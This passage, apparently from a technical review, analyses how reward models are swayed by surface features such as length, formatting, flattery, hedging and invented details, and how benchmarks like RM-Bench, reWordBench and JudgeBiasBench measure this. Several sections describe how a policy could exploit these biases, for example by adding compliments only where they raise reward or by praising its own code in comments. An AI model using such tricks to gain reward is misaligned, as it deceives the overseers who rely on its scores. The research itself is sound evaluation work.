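The same kind of rewriting can correct a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then fine-tuned the reward models to favor the unchanged preferred answer over the rewritten rejected one, using between 500 and 1,000 new pairs for each feature. The average miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew rates and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

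The average hides a mixed result. The table gives changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for miscalibration.

| Feature | Change in skew rate | Change in miscalibration rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

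Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The intervals are probably wider than necessary because they treat the results before and after training as separate samples, although the pairs were the same. Even so, the changes for the other features are small. For length, the reward models chose the longer answer less often after training but did not get much better at choosing the answer that people preferred.

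The training overcorrected for structure and sycophancy. The reward models already favored flattering answers less often than people did, and the training widened that gap. This counts as worse miscalibration, but a developer who thinks flattery should not raise the reward at all might prefer this result.

In the new pairs, the answer with the list or the technical terms is always the worse one, so the pairs teach a reward model that these features are signs of a bad answer, not just that they are irrelevant. GPT-4o also rewrote the responses for both the training and test pairs, using the same instructions. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to how GPT-4o adds jargon, and a policy might add it differently.

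### Rewrites that change the substance

The second rewrite cancels incidental changes, but not changes of substance that come with the feature. In one of RATE's examples, GPT-4o had to make a description of a criminal justice degree more negative, and it changed what the degree is "able to" do for a graduate into what it is "unable to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 after the second rewrite. Both methods attribute about 0.07 points to sentiment, even though the first rewrite had turned a true statement into its opposite.

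The first rewrite can also remove content that the second cannot restore. An answer listing five hit songs scored 0.102 for a request for examples. When GPT-4o made it less helpful, only "Here are some songs from the 2000s" was left, which scored 0.059. GPT-4o could not see the question or the original list when it tried to make the answer helpful again, so it wrote a friendlier introduction without the list, which scored 0.068. The second rewrite therefore made the estimated effect of helpfulness less accurate, lowering it from 0.043 to 0.009.

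Some features don't apply to every answer. For example, the rewriter changed a neutral question about folding clothes "so that they're always the same size" to say "annoyingly the same size." Sometimes the rewriter also fails to change the feature. When instructed to remove an opening vowel, it turned "Up until" into "Until." Reber and colleagues recommend reading samples and revising the instructions until such problems become rare.

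Vagueness, as Bharadwaj and colleagues test it, is hard to defend as a surface feature. They instructed GPT-4o to mention many aspects of a topic without enough detail about any of them and, for the comparison text, to go deeper into one, so the two texts differ in substance by design. Preferring the vague text is a real fault in a reward model, but it reflects an error in assessing content more than a bias toward a style. Jargon is a borderline case because a technical term can be more precise for an expert and useless to anyone else.

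For the structure pairs, the paper's appendix repeats the instruction for removing flattery where it should give the one for removing structure. This is probably a copying error. But if GPT-4o did receive the flattery instruction, the comparison texts may have kept their lists, in which case the structure results would not isolate the effect of structure.

### How reliable is the human majority?

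With fewer than 100 usable pairs per feature, sampling error alone can be about 10 points in either direction. The majority judgments were also noisy, because the three people judging each pair often disagreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3. The rate for length was 71.9%, so all three people agreed on only about 16% of those pairs, compared with about 22% for sycophancy. Random choices between two responses would be unanimous 25% of the time, or somewhat less often with the option of a tie, which these participants had.

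So the verdict on a single length or sycophancy pair depended heavily on which three people judged it. Even a perfect model of the average person's taste would often disagree with such verdicts, and a 40% miscalibration rate for sycophancy may be largely this noise. The overall totals are more reliable. People chose the shorter version in 59 of 89 pairs, which is unlikely to be chance. Judges agreed much more often on vagueness, with all three giving the same verdict on about 57% of the pairs, but those three had designed the study and knew what it was about.

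Like Arena's voters, the participants may have responded to the features under study. They had to explain their choices but spent only three or four minutes on the task, so they probably checked few facts. Neither rate can show whether a shared preference is justified, but tests can do so when questions have known correct answers.

### Tests that rewrite only once

Tests now commonly use rewritten pairs. JudgeBiasBench, one of the test sets in *BiasReducer* (2026), covers seven features, including authority, assertiveness and sentiment. But many tests compare an original directly with its rewrite, which brings back the problem RATE was meant to solve.

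In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a score for how well an answer reflects the question. To check that style does not affect the score, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite 300 good answers in a different style with the same facts. The original scored higher up to 87.7% of the time. This may be because padding and flattery do not raise the score, but it could also be partly because text scores higher when GPT-4o mini has not rewritten it. Rewriting the new versions back into the original style and comparing the two rewrites would separate these explanations.

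He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use single rewrites more safely. They argue that researchers' preset features are often too coarse, so they have a language model propose specific ones. They then add each proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer of a pair and remove it from the higher-scoring one. A feature passes only if adding it raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. Any polishing during the rewrite would tend to raise the reward in both cases, so polishing alone cannot easily produce a pass. When GPT-4o proposed the features for FsfairX, 35.6% passed. The best model that He and colleagues trained for the task reached 48.4%, so about half of its plausible proposals still failed.

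Another way to allow for incidental changes is to measure them separately. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and a language model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Merely rephrasing a sentence changed almost as many answers (14.1%), so the first figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias. The researchers therefore recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many words. Their experiments concern edits to questions, but the same check would work for reward models. It would show how much a score moves after any edit, while RATE estimates whether one feature raises or lowers the score on average. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) instead offer a statistical correction that removes the variation that other properties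 of the text can explain.

### Ordinary answers and optimized ones

Each of these estimates describes the answers in a particular dataset, as rewritten by a particular model, but a policy in training can produce answers outside that set. GPT-4o determines how much to lengthen an answer, and it may add a few sentences where a policy would learn to add ten paragraphs. The effect measured for a few extra sentences may not hold for ten extra paragraphs.

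An average effect can also hide the cases that a policy would exploit. Suppose a compliment lowers the score by 0.1 points on 95% of prompts and raises it by 3 points on the other 5%. The average effect is about 0.06 points, which looks harmless. But a policy that learned to add compliments only where they raise the score would gain an average of 0.15 points per prompt from flattery alone. Researchers would have to look at the whole distribution of effects to notice this, and with one pair per prompt, RATE's individual estimates are too noisy to show that distribution well.

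A content-matched pair varies one feature and holds the others fixed, but a policy can change several features together. *Reward Bias Substitution* names sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be entangled with a correction for length. After such a correction, a reward model could pass a rewriting test for length while the policy trained on it became more flattering. Testing each feature separately would catch this only if flattery were among the features tested and the test used answers like those the policy had learned to write.

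## Benchmarks that set style against correctness

A content-matched pair shows how far a surface feature moves a reward model's score, but not whether the feature can make a wrong answer beat a correct one. A small bonus for bullet points matters less if correct answers still outscore wrong ones. Researchers can test whether they do by pairing a plain correct answer with a wrong one that is longer or better formatted. Because they know in advance which answer is right, they don't need a panel's preferences, which Bharadwaj and colleagues relied on.

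### Nine comparisons for each question

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains such pairs for 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. For the general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, and the researchers made it insert factual errors by using a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training. People checked both versions. In mathematics and programming, GPT-4o attempted each problem several times, and the researchers kept one attempt that passed an automatic check and one that failed. In the safety items, the wrong answer either helps with a dangerous request or refuses a harmless one, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game.

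The error can be a single word. In one example, the correct answer is that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong version replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A public reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 points and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a mention of the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics didn't correct the error, but it raised the wrong answer's score by 0.19 points to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer wrong answer should beat the correct one 54% of the time.

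Each answer comes in three styles. GPT-4o first wrote detailed answers with markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. It then removed the markdown to make a plain detailed version, and summarized that version to make a concise one. Pairing the three correct versions with the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons.

The table shows how a reward model that scored answers only by length would do on one question. The numbers in parentheses are the average lengths, in tokens, of RM-Bench's general-knowledge answers.

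| | Wrong, concise (40) | Wrong, detailed (406) | Wrong, detailed with markdown (489) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, concise (40) | Normal: tie | Hard: fail | Hard: fail |
| Correct, detailed (351) | Easy: pass | Normal: fail | Hard: fail |
| Correct, detailed with markdown (423) | Easy: pass | Easy: pass | Normal: fail |

In the three Easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. In the Normal comparisons the styles match, and in the Hard comparisons the wrong answer is more elaborate. The length-only model gets 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. On Normal, it does worse than chance because the wrong answers tend to be longer.

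With equal lengths, a reward model that counts words would average 50% over the nine comparisons, the same as one that picks at random. The overall average therefore cannot distinguish the two, so readers have to look at the three scores separately.

Hard accuracy depends on how well a reward model detects errors as well as on how much it rewards style, so a low Hard score does not prove that the model rewards style heavily. Suppose a model adds just 0.01 points for each step up in style. If it otherwise gives correct and wrong code the same score, those 0.01 points decide every comparison, and its Hard accuracy is 0%. If it gives correct code a full extra point, the same style bonus never changes the outcome, and its Hard accuracy is 100%.

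### The results in 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The table gives the percent accuracy of five of them, averaged over the four subject areas.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| NCSOFT's OffsetBias model | 84.6 | 72.2 | 50.2 |
| FsfairX | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 |
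| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the highest overall average, 70.1%, but it and 12 others in the top 20 did worse than guessing when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. Converting the Skywork model's accuracies to log-odds gives a rough estimate of how much style mattered. Correctness contributed about 1.1 when the styles matched. A more elaborate style in the correct answer added 1.0, and a plainer one subtracted 1.2, so style had about as much effect as correctness.

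RATE found no length bias in NCSOFT's model, but on RM-Bench the model still had a 34-point gap between Easy and Hard. The gap was 43 points for FsfairX, whose biases NCSOFT had set out to correct. The RATE and RM-Bench results are compatible because RM-Bench's styles differ in formatting as well as length, and its answers differ in length far more than a typical rewrite differs from its original.

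The averages also hide large differences between subjects. The Skywork model averaged 95.7% on safety, where the wrong answer does something obviously different from the correct one. On Hard comparisons, it scored only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in programming. The programming result is more surprising, since the longest wrong answers there were only about a third longer than the concise ones. But the model averaged 54.5% on programming over all nine comparisons, so it could hardly tell working code from broken code, and even a slight preference for style could decide the result.

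Giving correctness its own score did not solve this. Nemotron-340B-Reward outputs separate scores for correctness and verbosity, among other qualities. Its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers on safety, but in mathematics and programming the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

Some failures on Hard may be defensible. A general-knowledge answer of 400 tokens with one wrong detail could be more useful than a correct one of 40 tokens, depending on the detail. This defense is much weaker in mathematics, where the final result is either right or wrong. GPT-4o may also have dropped the inserted error when it summarized a wrong answer, which would make the concise "wrong" version correct.

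### Do the scores predict what a policy will learn?

Liu and colleagues checked their benchmark against four policies that another team had trained with PPO. Each policy had a different reward model, trained on a different preference dataset of about 60,000 examples. The reward models with higher Hard accuracy on general knowledge produced policies whose benchmark scores dropped less under style control. This result favors the benchmark, but with only four policies it could easily be luck.

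They also compared the reward models' scores with the policies' performance in mathematics, programming and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for the older RewardBench. The paper's abstract calls the relationship strong, which overstates the result. The p-values are consistent with only 12 data points, one for each of four reward models in three subjects, and points from the same reward model are not independent. The researchers also used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for programming, because code nearly always comes in the same format. With so little data, a choice like this can affect the correlation.

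### An accidental clue in a standard benchmark

RewardBench contained an unintended surface cue. In its mathematics items, the final result always appears in a box in the correct answer and under the heading "Answer" in the wrong one. A reward model could therefore pick the correct answer from its format without checking the mathematics.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, swapped the formats of the correct and wrong answers. The accuracy of a newer version of the Skywork model fell from over 95% to 73%. Because the format pointed to the correct answer before the swap and the wrong one after it, the model's accuracy without such a clue is probably between those two figures. Across the ten reward models tested, accuracy fell by about 10 points on average, but InternLM2-20B was unaffected.

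The format swap is one of 28 changes in reWordBench, all of which should preserve either the meaning of the text or the ranking of the two answers. Some are mechanical, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate noise, such as typos and speech-recognition errors, and the rest apply only to mathematics, code or safety. The table gives the accuracy of the same Skywork model before and after some of the changes. The accuracy before the change varies because each change applies to a different set of items.

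| Change | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% |
| One letter missing from 30% of words | 91% → 88% |
| A paraphrase by Llama 3 70B | 91% → 75% |
| The comment "bad" after every line of both programs | 93% → 93% |
| "Bad" after every line of the correct program, "good" after every line of the wrong one | 93% → 22% |
| The other program's code added at the end, where it never runs | 93% → 15% |

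Most of the changes affect both answers equally, so they test whether a ranking is stable, not whether style can beat correctness. The "bad" and "good" comments do test this, because they favor the wrong program without changing what either program does. With these comments added, eight of the ten reward models chose the wrong program more often than the correct one. A policy that learned to praise its own code in comments might gain reward from some of these models.

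The 16-point drop after paraphrasing is harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues could not strictly guarantee that the paraphrases kept the meaning, and Llama may have reduced the difference in quality between good and mediocre answers. Other results clearly point to unstable scoring. For example, the reward model QRM-Llama3.1-8B picked the correct program 70% of the time in the original items and 91% of the time when every line of both programs was followed by "bad".

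The paper breaks the drops down by category for a reward model that the researchers trained themselves in the standard way. The last column is for a second model, which had an extra term in its training loss:

α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Here ỹ is a paraphrase of the answer y, so the term penalizes the model for scoring the two differently.

| Category | Standard model: accuracy | Standard model: drop | Second model: drop |
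| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 15.3 points | 7.9 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 16.6 points | 8.7 points |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 9.2 points | 5.8 points |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6% → 65.9% | 20.7 points | 15.8 points |

The second model learned only from paraphrases, but it also became more robust to the other changes. Its accuracy on the original items was 2 to 6 points lower than the standard model's. On the changed items it was more accurate in every category except safety, so a smaller drop in accuracy does not always mean a better reward model.

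### Reward models that penalize length

RM-Bench's Hard comparisons reveal a preference for elaborate answers, but a reward model that prefers plainer answers would do well on them. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, for example, had an accuracy of 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, where the correct answer is the plainer one. If models were ranked by Hard accuracy alone, it would lead the 2024 top 20 by 13 points.

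*One Bias After Another* tested for both preferences with grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. Llama then made the correct answer more verbose. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184, and the verbose correct ones 477. A reward model should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

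None of the five reward models reliably chose the correct answer both when it was concise and when it was verbose. The oldest, based on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose it when it was verbose. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer the incorrect answer when the correct one was verbose. The paper attributes this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length, which apparently overcorrected it.

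It is reasonable to score the verbose answer lower, because 477 words is too long for a problem that takes 171, but letting the penalty outweigh correctness is a mistake. Llama may also have introduced errors while lengthening some answers, which would justify part of the penalty.

The same reward model can seem to favor length in one test and penalize it in another. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B penalized verbosity on the GSM8K problems, but its scores had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length across the answers in RewardBench 2. That correlation compares answers to different prompts, and some of the longer answers may have been better.

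Comparing answers to the same prompt is more informative. With 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, the correlation between length and reward had an average size of 0.10 across the five models. Singhal and colleagues found averages of 0.55 to 0.72 in their 2023 reward models. The prompts and the models that wrote the answers differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the simple preference for longer answers has become much weaker.

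### Uncertainty and familiar phrasing

Tone can also outweigh correctness. *One Bias After Another* added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to answers from four sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. A sensible reward model would rank the answers in the order direct correct, hedged correct, hedged wrong, direct wrong. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, so a policy that answered wrongly would get more reward if it left out the hedge.

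In a related test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which label received the highest reward. Ideally, a reward model would favor high confidence only on questions where it could identify the right answer. The correlation between the favored label and the model's correctness ranged from about 0 to 0.35.

The reward models were also vulnerable to suggestions from the user. When the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to questions the models otherwise got right, the models favored that wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

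A less obvious cue is which language model an answer sounds like. The researchers took 4,800 answers written by 24 language models and calculated how probable each answer was under ten other models or versions. For each of the ten, they subtracted the median for the others to measure how much more an answer resembled that model's writing than theirs. The correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for individual language models. The answers were not matched for content, so some of the correlation may arise because certain models write better answers. The correlation would still be a reason for caution when training a policy whose phrasing the reward model already favors.

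### Adding a bias to the worse answer

RM-Bench varies only length and formatting. JudgeBiasBench (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, 2026) covers 12 biases. Seven concern the writing itself: length, formatting, citations, confident wording, flattery or agreement, emotional tone, and specific-sounding detail. The others concern the order of the answers, statements about the writer's gender or race, and cues in the judge's prompt, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer one answer.

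The researchers began with 500 pairs per bias from a dataset of human preferences. For the seven writing biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash removed or weakened the feature in the better answer and added it to the worse one. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared the rewritten answers, and the researchers kept a pair only if the model's choice still matched the original human preference. This left between 291 and 397 pairs for each of the seven biases.

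Their main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

BSR = (verdicts that were right before the rewriting and wrong after it) / (verdicts that were right before it)

This separates bias from ordinary error better than accuracy does, because it doesn't count a judge as biased if it was wrong from the start. The table shows the rate in percent for three LLM judges and two reward models. The last column is the net fall in accuracy in percentage points, calculated from the paper's counts of changed verdicts.

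| Judge | Accuracy before | Length | Formatting | Confident wording | All biases tested | Net fall in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 35.2 | 21.5 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 12.3 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 23.3 | 14.2 |
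| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0 | 15.5 | 20.4 | 6.3 | 11.4 | 1.5 |

The two reward models at the bottom were almost equally accurate on the original pairs, so ordinary accuracy would not have revealed that one was twice as sensitive to the added biases as the other.

The gap between the two reward models looks even larger in net terms. For the Skywork model, 288 verdicts changed from right to wrong and 243 changed from wrong to right, a net loss of 45. Its BSR would be above zero even if the rewriting had only made its verdicts noisier, without favoring either answer. For the other model, 588 verdicts changed from right to wrong and 161 from wrong to right, a net loss of 427, which is much clearer evidence of a bias toward the added features.

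Gemini's filter complicates both measures. It removed pairs in which the rewriting had reversed the order of quality, as intended, but also pairs in which the order had not changed and the added style had led Gemini to prefer the worse response. The remaining pairs may therefore be easier than the original set, and results on them probably understate any bias that other judges share with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

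### Votes that went against the longer answer

All these benchmarks rely on a language model to write or change the answers. *BiasReducer* introduces Arena-StyleConflict, which uses real answers and votes from Arena without any rewriting. The researchers sampled 1,000 answer pairs from English conversations with a single prompt, no code and a clear winner. In each pair, the voter chose the shorter answer, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much markdown formatting.

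The researchers then scored five public reward models on three benchmarks. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent before they modified it.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, Hard | JudgeBiasBench, seven writing biases | Arena-StyleConflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0 | 73.9 | 22.9 |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3 | 57.8 | 50.7 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9 | 70.1 | 34.1 |
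| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9 | 70.1 | 36.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| Average | 52.5 | 67.0 | 32.8 |

The models averaged 52.5% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, which is just above guessing, mostly because they averaged 84.7% on the safety items. They averaged about 37% on the other three subjects together, and only 26% on general knowledge. The overall average would fall to 46.0% under RM-Bench's official method, which gives equal weight to each subject rather than each item.

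The reward models rank differently from one benchmark to another, which a single "style robustness" score would hide. The Skywork model leads on the first two benchmarks but comes fourth on Arena-StyleConflict, while InternLM2-7B is last on JudgeBiasBench and first on Arena-StyleConflict.

These five are not the strongest reward models available in 2026. None has more than 8 billion parameters, and RM-Mistral-7B and InternLM2-7B were already in RM-Bench's 2024 results. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, trained on 26 million selected preference pairs, as the state of the art in resisting length and formatting biases on RM-Bench. The table includes one of the family's smaller versions, so its 60.0% probably understates what the family can do. The 8-billion-parameter version's small net loss on JudgeBiasBench also suggests this.

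### When a good score reflects the opposite bias

A rule that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on Arena-StyleConflict, because the shorter answer won every vote in the set. Unlike RM-Bench, it has no Easy comparisons to expose such a rule. InternLM2-7B's lead could mean that it recognizes quality better, or only that its scores favor long answers less than the other models' scores do.

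The selection also makes low scores look worse than they are. Suppose voters compare a long and a short answer in 1,000 pairs, the long answer is better in 700 of them, and each voter identifies the better answer 75% of the time. The short answer will win 400 votes, of which 225 are correct and 175 are mistaken. A perfect judge would score only 56% on a benchmark made from those 400 pairs. Arena's voters tend to favor longer answers, so a reward model that accurately predicted the typical voter could also score badly on pairs chosen because the shorter answer won.

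Arena has no answer key, so a vote does not prove that an answer is correct. A voter may choose a short wrong answer because it is easier to read, and a reward model that prefers the longer correct answer will then lose a point. RM-Bench's mathematics and programming items avoid this problem because a program has checked the answers.

RM-Bench can also show when a correction has replaced one kind of error with another. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B and estimated how giving each training pair more weight would affect its performance on Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They then retrained it with weights chosen to improve Hard accuracy while giving up some Easy accuracy.

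| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| New weights | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, but Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, and the overall score barely changed. The new model relied less on style, since the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, and a reward model that ignored style completely would have no gap. It did not get better at recognizing correct answers, because its accuracy at matched styles fell slightly. For a developer who expects a policy to exploit the preference for style, this could be a good trade even with no gain in overall accuracy.

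The overall score also hid a large drop in the retrained model's performance on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers traced this drop to a small group of training pairs. They had used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so the gain on Hard is not fully independent evidence of improvement. On RewardBench 2, which they used as a separate check, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

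## Finding surface features that nobody listed in advance

A regression adjusts only for the features in its formula, and a rewriting test or benchmark covers only those its designers chose to vary. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, corrects five style biases, including length and the number of paragraphs, each chosen because earlier work or the paper's own experiments had shown that models exploit it. A reward model could pass tests for all five and still favor a feature that nobody had thought of.

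Discovery methods look for surface features that nobody listed in advance. A language model reads answers along with their reward scores or preference labels, and proposes features that might explain why some answers did better. Each feature is a short description, such as "ends with a friendly remark". Another model then writes pairs of answers that match in content but differ in that feature, and the researchers keep the features that change the score. Earlier rewriting tests also used content-matched pairs, but took their features from a list instead of the data.

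Proposals can also come from a model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses this activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find readable descriptions of preference data. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tried them on a reward model in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026). In their first experiments, this worked less well than having a language model read the answers, but they think the approach deserves more study.

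### How a typo led to triple spaces

Wang and colleagues searched for biases in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. They wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and conspiracy theories, and had language models generate prompts for each. Six open models answered the prompts. The researchers then gave another model several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and asked it to list features that seemed to go with the scores. They did not mention reward-model biases to this model, so that it would not simply recite known ones. They also reversed the scores, so that the answers the reward model had scored highest looked like the worst, which encouraged the other model to describe their faults.

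To test a proposal, a rewriter added the feature to ordinary answers. The researchers measured the average change in reward and how often an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version with the feature. They counted a feature as a bias if it raised the reward but the judge preferred it less than half the time. After each round of tests, a language model wrote four variations of each promising proposal. For questions about politics, one line of proposals developed like this:

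| Proposed feature | Average change in reward | Judge prefers it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

This line of investigation started with a typo in one of the sampled answers. The first two features proposed, typos and repeated words, lowered the reward, but varying them led to triple spaces, which raised it. Triple spaces also raised the reward on many of the other conversational topics, but not all. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that never writes triple spaces may never learn to exploit this.

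Testing so many proposals will produce some false discoveries. The search tried 320 features per topic. If all were worthless but each had a 5% chance of passing, about 16 would pass. Wang and colleagues therefore retested the last ten features for each topic on new prompts, with three rewriters and a stricter threshold. They then removed duplicates and harmless features by hand, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. In a final test on unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

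These checks handle chance better than they handle careless rewriting. To save money, the researchers compared each rewrite with the original answer, which usually lacked the feature. Without a second rewrite like RATE's, incidental polishing counts toward the feature's effect. Using three rewriters helps only with changes that the three do not share.

One of the 17 candidates was a short quotation attributed to a named official, in answers about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was part of a broader problem the search had not identified, so they tested invented details in general. These raised the reward by an average of 2.52 points, which corresponds to winning 93% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula, but the judge preferred them only 15.6% of the time. Inventing facts is a fault of substance, but a made-up quotation also makes an answer look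 better sourced.

### Six features from 50 pairs

The search has to start again for each topic. He et al. instead trained a model to propose features for any new pair of answers. The model first learned to imitate GPT-4o's proposals. Further training favored proposals that had passed the team's two-way test of adding and removing the feature.

He and colleagues used this model, RewardExplainer, to look for biases in RM-Mistral-7B with only 50 pairs of answers. They kept a feature only if it passed the two-way test and came from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the remaining features, which left six. The paper illustrates these with a question about a model's expected accuracy, to which the plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

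| Feature | Change to the plain answer |
| --- | --- |
| Padding | States the 70% figure again in a second sentence |
| Polished wording | "Can expect" becomes "may anticipate" |
| Repeating the user's details | Opens with the earlier accuracy of 68%, which the user had mentioned |
| Broader scope | Adds that one could also consider precision and recall |
| Decisive wording | "Can expect" becomes "should expect" |
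| Quantified uncertainty | Adds a confidence of roughly 80–90% |

Most researchers already had padding and decisive wording on their lists of surface features. Repeating the user's details is less obvious, and a test of length alone would not distinguish it from padding.

The two-way test is a weak screen because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If edits moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of the proposals would pass. With several proposals for each of 50 pairs, some of the features that passed probably did so by chance.

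A retraining experiment gives better evidence. He and colleagues added the six features to rejected answers and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better answer. Its accuracy on JudgeBiasBench rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. At least some of the six must therefore correspond to real weaknesses, although the experiment does not show which. For a small Skywork model, the same procedure with separately discovered features raised accuracy from 75.8% to 76.6%. Ordinary data raised it to 76.4%, so the discovered features added almost nothing.

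### Cues inside a benchmark

Discovery methods can also examine the preference data itself. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had GPT-4o read examples without their labels and propose surface patterns. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, so no model has to judge whether an answer contains the pattern. The researchers then checked whether each pattern was more common among preferred or rejected answers, corrected for the number of patterns tested, and repeated the check on held-out data.

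They ran this on six parts of RewardBench 2. The table shows some of the patterns that passed. The last column is calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

| Part of the benchmark | Pattern | Answers with it | Answers without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Focus (staying on topic) | More than 300 words | 82% rejected | 42% rejected |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | 81% rejected | 41% rejected |
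| Safety | Apologetic words | 89% preferred | 24% preferred |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | 86% preferred | 21% preferred |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | 47% preferred | 24% preferred |

The method found length, formatting and refusal phrases, though nobody had specified them in advance. Ravuru and Srivastava describe these as known reward-model biases, but they did not test a reward model here. The results are correlations in the benchmark, and in Focus they are negative for long answers and lists. A reward model that simply gives longer answers lower scores could therefore do well on that part, as it could on Arena-StyleConflict. The phrase in the mathematics answers may appear only because one of the models that wrote them uses it often.

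Ravuru and Srivastava's main experiments, on text classifiers, show that a correlation in the data is not enough to establish that a model relies on a pattern. They found ten patterns in a set of sentence pairs and edited them out to see whether the classifiers' predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. The pattern with the strongest correlation failed the test for both classifiers, although only 27 edited examples were available for it.

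### Predicting the preferred answer from style alone

A simpler check tests whether style reveals the right answer, without identifying which feature is responsible. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) used it in *Personalized RewardBench* on a benchmark of 2,830 questions with information about what each user wanted. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the user's wishes and one that avoided them. The two answers came from different instructions, so they might also differ in style.

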